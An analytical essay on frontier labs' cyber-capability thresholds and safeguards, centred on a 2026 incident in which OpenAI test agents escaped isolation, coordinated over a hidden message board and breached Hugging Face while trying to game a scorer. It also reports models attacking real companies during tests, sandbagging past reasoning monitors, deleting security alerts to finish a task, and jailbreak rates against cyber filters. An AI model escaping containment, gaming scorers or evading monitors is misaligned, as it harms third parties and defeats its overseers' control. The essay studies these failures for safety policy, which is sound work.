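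The last objection is that nobody knows a model's capabilities in advance, so a developer cannot tie safeguards to a threshold before finding out whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) similarly says that the company tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

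The objection is right about capability, but before a run starts, a developer does know whether the model will have tools, whether its refusals are weaker than usual, what the sandbox connects to and how capable the previous model was. It can base safeguards on those facts and relax the safeguards if the test results are reassuring.

A framework can leave a gap even if some of its duties begin before release. If those duties depend on a test result, they cannot protect anyone from what the model does during the test.

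### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The attack that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, and an internal research model of similar scale, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the internal model "even more capable" than Sol and said that both models had reduced refusals of cyber requests for the tests.

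The problems began during RL training runs in May and June, when agents that should have been isolated found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders handling the problem did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

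By 8 July the agents were online again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on dozens of servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Some of this later activity came from another internal model from the same family as Astra, with different post-training.

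Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had been unaware of its involvement for about a week.

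OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Forlini reports that they found 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and 700 of those agents had gone on to take part in the attack. OpenAI had initially said that the models broke in to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the flags by cheating. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those flags as legitimate. This was pointless because OpenAI was using a different version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had found its flag.

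The incident is good evidence for the first two steps of the argument, except on the severity of the harm. No customer or malicious employee was involved, so vetting users would have made no difference. The problem also started before the July tests. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that probing of systems outside the task and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common over the run. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it. Safeguards introduced only at the testing stage would have been too late to prevent the model from learning this behaviour.

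### What OpenAI's framework required at that stage

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. In a preview of Sol, OpenAI cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI did not give a level for the internal model in its August reports, but considered it more capable than Sol, so it is probably at least High.

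If both models had reached the High capability threshold, the framework required security controls during development. Controls such as limits on who can access a model mainly keep people away from it and do less to contain the model. The framework also required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which is more relevant here. OpenAI could argue that this requirement did not apply, because few staff used the internal model and a test is arguably not a deployment. But the number of staff is a poor measure of scale when more than a thousand agents are running.

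OpenAI had used a different argument earlier in the year. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High threshold for cyber capability, without the required misalignment safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI would struggle to use this defence again for agents that operated for days without human direction.

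A model at the Critical level would have needed stronger safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI deployed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several outside experts thought the internal model had reached that level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said this was the plain reading of the framework but accepted that it could be disputed, because the flaws the agents exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level and said it was conducting a review.

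Even if the experts were right, OpenAI had not identified the model as Critical when the tests began, and ExploitGym was one of the tests that could have led OpenAI to do so. So the framework imposed some duties at this stage, but none clearly required OpenAI to monitor these tests.

### Whether existing safeguards would have helped

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI ran them on many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. It later concluded that the monitoring system it had in August would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

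There are two reasons for caution about this estimate. OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff received one and let the run continue.

The tests also lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks certain actions before the first can take them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. Giving the models the instructions and supporting software from its products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task.

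OpenAI says these safeguards could detect the incident, which is a weaker claim than saying they would have prevented it. The filters would have flagged the test itself, since its purpose was to see whether the models could write exploits. OpenAI could hardly have gotten a useful result if the filters had blocked that work. Auto-review and better instructions are more promising because they can target actions outside the task.

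But even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough in a large test. If 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six. In July, one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that hundreds of others were using it within hours.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. In September, it added a fourth, from January, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in cyber tests of the kind that Anthropic runs before release, without its usual cyber safeguards. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test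 systems connected.

In the most damaging of the first three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

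Anthropic said the three attacks relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A model can therefore do harm during a test even when it is far from a Critical cyber capability. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so no capability finding under it would have triggered safeguards against these attacks.

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had trusted what the models wrote about their beliefs too much. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that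 it was on the real internet, it kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic also tested its safeguards and found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on OpenAI's estimate of what its own monitors would have caught.

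On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another incident involving Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, this time after the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic confirmed this.

Meta's incident became public in the same week. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, had mistakenly given a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed the incident, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cited an earlier press report that identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's internal safeguards were adequate and how it authorised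 tests with reduced guardrails.

Google's cases were the last to become public, on 18 September. A Gemini model had entered real companies' systems three times during testing, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. According to press reports quoted by Willison (2026), Google had known since July but didn't think the cases were worth disclosing, because the model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google's cyber threshold covers only misuse, and nobody had misused the model, so the threshold would not have required any safeguard against what it did.

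## How the cyber thresholds are worded and how a crossing is decided

Guessing passwords, as Gemini did, is one of the oldest hacking techniques, and defenders know how to stop it. The cyber thresholds describe much rarer skills. OpenAI describes these skills in the most detail, but the people who apply its wording must still use a lot of judgement.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, presumably flaws that an attacker could use. The main concern at this level is volume, because skilled people already carry out such attacks and a High model would make them cheaper and more frequent.

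A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The second is that, when told only the broad goal, it can devise "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish. A developer might test for the first by giving the model the current versions of a dozen important programs and checking whether it produces exploits. Testing for the second would take something closer to a war game, in which the model receives an instruction such as "shut down this company's factories" and has to do everything else itself.

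OpenAI does not define the key words in its table of thresholds, so each of them can be read in more than one way.

"Many" could mean three systems or three hundred. OpenAI describes the danger at this level as exploits "for all software", which suggests a large number. Nobody can test a model against all software, so OpenAI has to generalise from a sample. It doesn't say how large or varied that sample should be. Variety matters because exploiting two browsers built on the same engine is little more evidence than exploiting one.

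"Hardened" is a matter of degree. Since the High level mentions "reasonably hardened" targets, the plain "hardened" at Critical is presumably stricter. It could mean software with the strong defences that its makers normally ship, or software with every available protection switched on and specialists watching the network. An up-to-date browser on an ordinary laptop fits only the first description. The first condition also requires the systems to be "critical", and it is unclear whether a browser qualifies because the operators of critical systems such as power stations use one.

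"Without human intervention" cannot rule out all human involvement, because someone has to start the model. Involvement after that point is harder to classify. For example, a person who tells a model that its exploit fails on the latest version of a program and asks it to try again has supplied no hacking expertise, but has noticed a problem that the model missed.

The word "novel" appears only in the second condition. OpenAI's examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days or new methods of command and control (how attackers direct machines they have taken over). If one new zero-day is enough, an otherwise conventional break-in would count, even though "novel" most naturally means that the plan of attack has to be new. The second condition would then be much easier to meet than it sounds, especially as it does not require "many" targets.

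The phrase about severity is the oddest. OpenAI probably means "up to and including the most severe", because a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws would be just as dangerous as one that could also exploit minor ones.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the wording of the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model might help human attackers enormously long before it could replace them. This is a good objection to the examples OpenAI chose, but a model that helped attackers that much would arguably have removed a bottleneck and so met the High threshold anyway. It would not meet the Critical threshold, however much damage the attackers did with it.

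### Google's and Anthropic's approaches

Google instead defines its cyber level by harm. A model reaches the level if it provides enough extra help ("uplift") with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that made a criminal gang ten times as productive could reach this level even if the gang still did much of the work.

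However, expected harm is very hard to measure. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 3%. It would add 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year in expected harm. A benchmark can show whether the model finds certain flaws, but it cannot measure these probabilities, which depend on who wants to attack, how quickly defenders install fixes and what other tools are available. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

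Google also has only one cyber level, because none of its lower tracked levels covers cyber. The only earlier warning is the alert threshold, which can be based on expert opinion as well as test scores.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but its models' hacking skills could matter as evidence about sabotage under its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. That threshold concerns models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Hacking ability alone would not make a model cross it.

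Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed any of its thresholds. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The same model could therefore be rated Critical by OpenAI, fall on either side of Google's threshold depending on a forecast of damage, and have no cyber classification at Anthropic.

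### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

OpenAI uses automated benchmarks, trials led by its own experts and tests by outsiders. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on every new model, but most use prepared exercises that only approximate a real attack. An expert-led trial against current software is much closer to the wording of the threshold, but it takes specialists days or weeks, so few are run. Outside testers bring their own targets and have less at stake in the result, but they are not fully independent. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes Irregular, one such tester, as a lab that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments.

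OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may fail only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, lists further training, better prompting, longer runs and different supporting software as things that might bring out more ability. In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day.

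*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a lower bound is the wrong kind of estimate when testing is meant to show that a model is *not* dangerous. It recommends adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better testing methods. For instance, if a model solves 40% of the tasks and better tools might plausibly add 15 percentage points, the developer should treat the result as 55%. OpenAI's framework mentions no such buffer.

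A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and it can hardly have been hiding much in the cyber tests where it scored close to 100%. But a low score from a model that can sandbag with so little detection would be less reassuring than the same score from an older model.

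High scores cause a different problem. Once the best models solve nearly all of a test, it is saturated, and evaluators can use it to confirm that a model has reached a certain level but not to measure how far beyond that level it is. Saturation can happen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on one in November. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models went from near zero on its hardest tier of tasks in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

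OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used to assess High cyber capability before it tested Astra, because they were saturated. In one of the replacements, SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%, so SRE-Bench was almost saturated the first time OpenAI reported results on it.

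### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. Based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It published no scores at that point. It immediately tightened security and monitoring, and kept testing.

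OpenAI had used this kind of precautionary designation before. In December 2025, Axios reported that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cyber. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Anthropic's older policy had made such caution a general rule.

The case for precaution is that OpenAI loses only some time and computation if it wrongly treats a model as Critical. If it waits for proof and the model is Critical, the model spends weeks in sandboxes that nobody has strengthened and that it may be able to break out of. Proof took 25 days in this case, and waiting would have been particularly hard to defend a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

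But a developer cannot apply "cannot rule out" literally to every model. If a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks a capability, developers can rule out hardly any strong model, and the designation would soon be meaningless. A developer also needs some positive evidence that the model is close to the threshold, which OpenAI said it had.

The interim status also fits awkwardly into the framework. OpenAI's August position was in effect a deep dive, the extra testing that the Safety Advisory Group can request, with stronger safeguards already in place. This sensibly filled a gap in the procedure, but OpenAI based its most important decision about Astra's development that month on a category its framework does not name.

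On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It repeated both conditions without saying which one Astra had met. Its plain-language summary resembles the first condition but is looser, with "well-protected" in place of "hardened" and "without a person guiding each step" in place of "without human intervention". A model that needed a person's help at one or two points would fit the summary but might not fit the threshold.

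### OpenAI's evidence

Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of a major browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the later fix, and has to build an exploit. OpenAI counts progress through 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the model chooses, and combines the results of five attempts. Partial progress on even one flaw would bring the score below 100%, so Astra must have run code of its choice at least once for every flaw. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

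OpenAI suspects contamination inflated this result, because Astra may have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. A real attacker could also exploit a published flaw on a computer whose owner had not installed the fixes. But the Critical threshold concerns zero-days, which a model cannot recall from published reports.

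OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 high-severity flaws in the same browser component that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved code execution much more often than Sol on this set, using far less output. Twenty flaws in one component are a small sample, and the model starts from a flaw that someone else found. Astra's unplanned discovery of two zero-days during the test, which it used in its exploits, is better evidence.

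Sandbox Bench is more directly relevant to training. OpenAI based the benchmark's 22 challenges on the kinds of software it uses in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on 1. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (which execute programs), five of the fourteen parsers (which read files), and one of the three egress proxies (which control what traffic can leave a network).

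The 45% is how often Astra gets through the innermost layer, not its chance of escaping from OpenAI's network. OpenAI says its security does not depend on the components in that layer, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. But an escape usually starts with the innermost layer, and OpenAI's previous generation of models almost never got through it.

The expert-led trials came closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI's specialists chose widely used, hardened targets, including a browser and an operating-system kernel, and asked Astra to compromise them using unreported flaws. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies or helpers that work on parts of the task).

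In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The specialists then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened system in less than 12 hours. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, so this kind of exploit is usually one step in a longer attack.

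These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in at least some hardened software. People noticed the problem with the first browser build and asked for a second attempt, so a strict reader could object to "without human intervention". This objection seems minor, because their only contribution was a correction about the target and Astra did all the security research.

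"Many" is harder to establish. OpenAI reported two successes in these trials. It said the targets *included* a browser and a kernel, so there may have been others that Astra failed against. OpenAI also didn't publish how often Astra would succeed if the experts repeated each trial. One success may be enough for an attacker, but without a count of the failures, it is hard to judge from two successes how widely the ability extends.

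### Irregular's results

Irregular's tests are broader. Its main benchmark, FrontierCyber, has a model attack real, current systems such as phones, databases and browsers. Each challenge has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but Irregular does not plant flaws or suggest a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that solving a challenge means compromising a commonly used system under controlled conditions.

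Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on FrontierCyber, on a set of long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and on shorter exercises called Atomic Challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
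| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | 0 solved | 0 solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra found zero-days that Sol had not. One of them let Astra run its own code on servers using a widely deployed database, including its latest release. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It had been less concerned about Sol, whose most severe discoveries GPT-5.5 had also made.

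However, Irregular also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. Since both Critical conditions refer to hardened targets, these results appear to contradict OpenAI's finding.

The Elite result is weaker evidence than it appears. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that Elite is a predicted level of difficulty, which the company assigns before any model attempts the challenge. The prediction depends on the defences, but also on other factors, such as how much access the model starts with and how many flaws it will probably need to combine. Irregular cautions that a single prediction can be wrong. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the bands do not track difficulty perfectly.

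Seven challenges is also a very small sample. If Astra had an independent 20% chance of solving each one, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With a 35% chance, it would do so about 5% of the time. The result makes it unlikely that Astra can routinely solve Elite challenges, but does not rule out that it could sometimes solve one.

Irregular's statement about fully hardened targets is harder to dismiss. Its browser challenge ran with the content sandbox off, so Astra's exploit would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's trial, Astra did escape the sandbox of an official release. The two results are compatible, because a model can fail in one set of tests and succeed in another, particularly with more time or help. OpenAI gave Astra a total of 41 hours and many subagents, whereas Irregular's method fixes the resources for each challenge in advance. If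 "hardened" means software with its normal, strong defences, OpenAI's browser result is a clear success, despite Astra's failures in Irregular's tests.

But if Critical requires success against *many* systems with *maximum* protection, the public evidence does not establish that Astra is Critical. OpenAI has described two successes that might qualify, and Irregular's much larger set of challenges added none. Irregular's results therefore conflict with the first condition if it is read this strictly, but not if phones, databases, browsers and kernels with ordinary strong defences all count as "hardened".

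The second condition leaves the question undecided. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through several stages. But success in a prepared scenario does not show that Astra can devise a new strategy against a hardened organisation. Its unchanged evasion score also matters, because such an organisation would have people and software looking for the attack.

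The looser reading of the first condition seems better. OpenAI wrote the threshold to mark a new kind of danger, and a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in current browsers and operating systems within two days presents that danger even if the best-defended networks can still keep it out. Waiting until a model could breach those networks too would make the warning very late. But OpenAI based its decision on a reasonable interpretation of unclear wording, and another company with the same results could have classified Astra as High.

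### Whether Critical needs a number

OpenAI published no numerical cut-off for Critical cyber capability, either in its framework or with Astra's results, although it did publish indicative thresholds for its biology tests. One test for Critical biological capability measures how well a model predicts the ability of certain viruses to enter cells. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, so readers can see that it fell below the threshold, even if they disagree with it. No comparable figure exists for ExploitBench or Sandbox Bench, so an outsider cannot tell whether 10 out of 22 was alarming in itself or only alongside the expert trials.

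Critics of vague wording worry more about future decisions than about the one on Astra, where OpenAI's judgement led it to accept more restrictions. A company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to decide that two systems are not "many", or that a browser is not "critical", and nobody outside could show that it had broken its own rule.

The usual reply is that fixed numbers soon go out of date, and the cyber tests support this. A cut-off based on the hacking exercises of August 2025 would have been out of date within months. Contamination can also raise a score above a cut-off without any new ability. Irregular warns that a challenge that needed exceptional skill can become routine once a flaw or technique becomes public, so comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another can be misleading even on identical challenges. Biology tests have had similar problems.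 OpenAI is retiring one partly because some versions of its models worked out how many correct answers there were from a label in the test software.

These are good reasons not to write a benchmark score permanently into a framework, but they don't justify doing without numbers. OpenAI could keep the present wording as the threshold and publish dated indicators for each round of testing, as it already does for biology. For the first condition, it could say in advance how many types of current software it will test, how long the model will have, what help people may give, and how many successes would count as "many". The targets would stay up to date because each round would use the latest releases. OpenAI would still need to use judgement when a model fell just short or a test proved flawed, but it would have to explain any departure from a standard it had set before seeing the results.

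## What the High cyber level already required

OpenAI had been releasing models under its High cyber safeguards for almost seven months when it placed Astra at Critical in September 2026. These safeguards are the baseline for judging what the Critical level added. In practice, they mostly protected against misuse, because OpenAI was much slower to build the safeguards against misaligned models.

### The three High standards

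In an appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes High standards for misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards and security controls. For misuse and misalignment, the company must show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm. It does this by establishing one or more claims about the model or the system around it. OpenAI suggests evidence for each claim.

| Risk | Claim | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
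|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users cannot get the model to help them cause harm | How much effort attackers need to get past the refusals; results of jailbreak bounties; how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier releases |
| Misuse | Monitoring catches abusers in time | How much harmful activity the monitors catch; how fast staff review alerts and fix jailbreaks; whether testers can open many accounts unnoticed |
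| Misuse | Only trustworthy people have access | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |
| Misalignment | The model cannot carry out long tasks alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misalignment | The model avoids harm even without instructions | Scenarios designed to provoke deception or harmful acts; records of past use |
| Misalignment | The model follows its instructions, which rule out harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests in which it keeps to the user's goals |
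| Misalignment | Overseers would stop the model in time | Trials in which a tester or a deliberately hostile model tries to evade the monitors; studies of whether people act on alerts |
| Misalignment | The model lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the system's protections; "canary" tests |

A canary test gives the model an easier version of a real barrier, such as a sandbox with obvious weaknesses. A model that cannot escape this sandbox is unlikely to escape the one OpenAI uses, and if it does escape, OpenAI learns of the risk before the real sandbox fails.

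OpenAI calls these lists illustrative, so it can meet a standard with other evidence. Some of the suggested evidence is much stronger than the rest. A developer can measure how many attacks a filter misses, but during a gradual release it learns only of abuse that someone notices. OpenAI also gives an attempt to escape a container, a common type of sandbox, as a sign that a model does not reliably follow instructions. After the July incident, OpenAI would have struggled to claim that the models involved reliably followed instructions.

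The security standard is firmer because OpenAI says it "will require" the listed practices. Staff may access only what they need for their jobs, and must log in with multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI must also encrypt data, isolate workloads, keep security staff on call around the clock, and have outside auditors regularly check its controls.

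Any well-run technology company would have most of these controls. OpenAI does not specify which attackers they have to stop, whereas Google does so by using RAND's security levels. Isolating workloads and dividing up the network are the measures most relevant to containing a model, but the framework sets no minimum strength for either.

### The first High designation

*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave an early public sign that OpenAI's models were close to the High level. Their scores on hacking-contest challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The December post also announced most of the misuse safeguards that OpenAI used two months later.

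OpenAI first applied the High cyber requirements to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent released on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model to hit High for cybersecurity. The company's formal position, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out.

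The contest score was not decisive, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the professional-level challenges. OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale the attack up or avoid detection. It tested for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had failed the consistency test.

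The biggest improvement was on Cyber Range, in which a model attacks a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the test software stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and the model failed the scenario after the company fixed this.

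These tests were still much easier than real attacks. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the designation a "conservative deployment posture" and reports that the model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

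So GPT-5.3-Codex may never have met the High threshold. But because OpenAI designated it High early, the company had several months' experience with the safeguards before it released more capable models.

### How the misuse safeguards worked

Cyber safeguards are difficult to design because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer wanting to fix the code or an attacker wanting to exploit it. OpenAI therefore sorted requests by risk. Low-risk requests included those for educational purposes. High-risk "dual-use" requests, which could serve attack or defence, included complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. Harmful requests would enable acts such as stealing credentials or damaging someone else's system.

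OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and refuse harmful ones. For high-risk dual-use requests, it trained the model to help as much as possible without giving the dangerous details. This training has limits even without a jailbreak, because a single request often reveals little about the user's intent.

The next layer was a monitor with two tiers. A fast classifier checked whether content was related to cybersecurity and, if so, passed it to a slower model, which reasoned about which risk category it belonged to and whether the user could safely see it. OpenAI could then block the answer or have an older model, GPT-5.2, respond instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, warned that this could also happen to people doing legitimate security work or work unrelated to security.

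A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous content it catches, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cyber content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught 88.8% of dangerous responses. If both figures applied to the same traffic, the two tiers together would catch about 80% (0.90 × 0.888). Precision on the difficult responses was 24.1%, so about three in four alerts were false. OpenAI accepted this to miss less dangerous content, but acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers.

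OpenAI also tracked risk across each account. Flagged sessions went through further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. The company could then warn the user, restrict access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, or ban the account. It planned to let businesses that built products on the model attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI could act against one abuser without cutting off the whole business.

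Security professionals routinely send requests that look suspicious, so these checks were likely to catch them too. Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's first trusted access programme in this area, gave them a way to keep working. At first, anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber capabilities, but people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. Companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed fewer restrictions could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited all these users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission.

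In tests on slightly earlier models, attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests. They found six complete ones, about one every 229 hours, and 14 partial ones. OpenAI took this as evidence that bypassing the monitor required a lot of effort. The average is misleading, though, because OpenAI also noticed that skilled groups succeeded faster and less skilled groups reported no universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about 10 hours. That jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the prohibited requests in a set OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 attempts per request.

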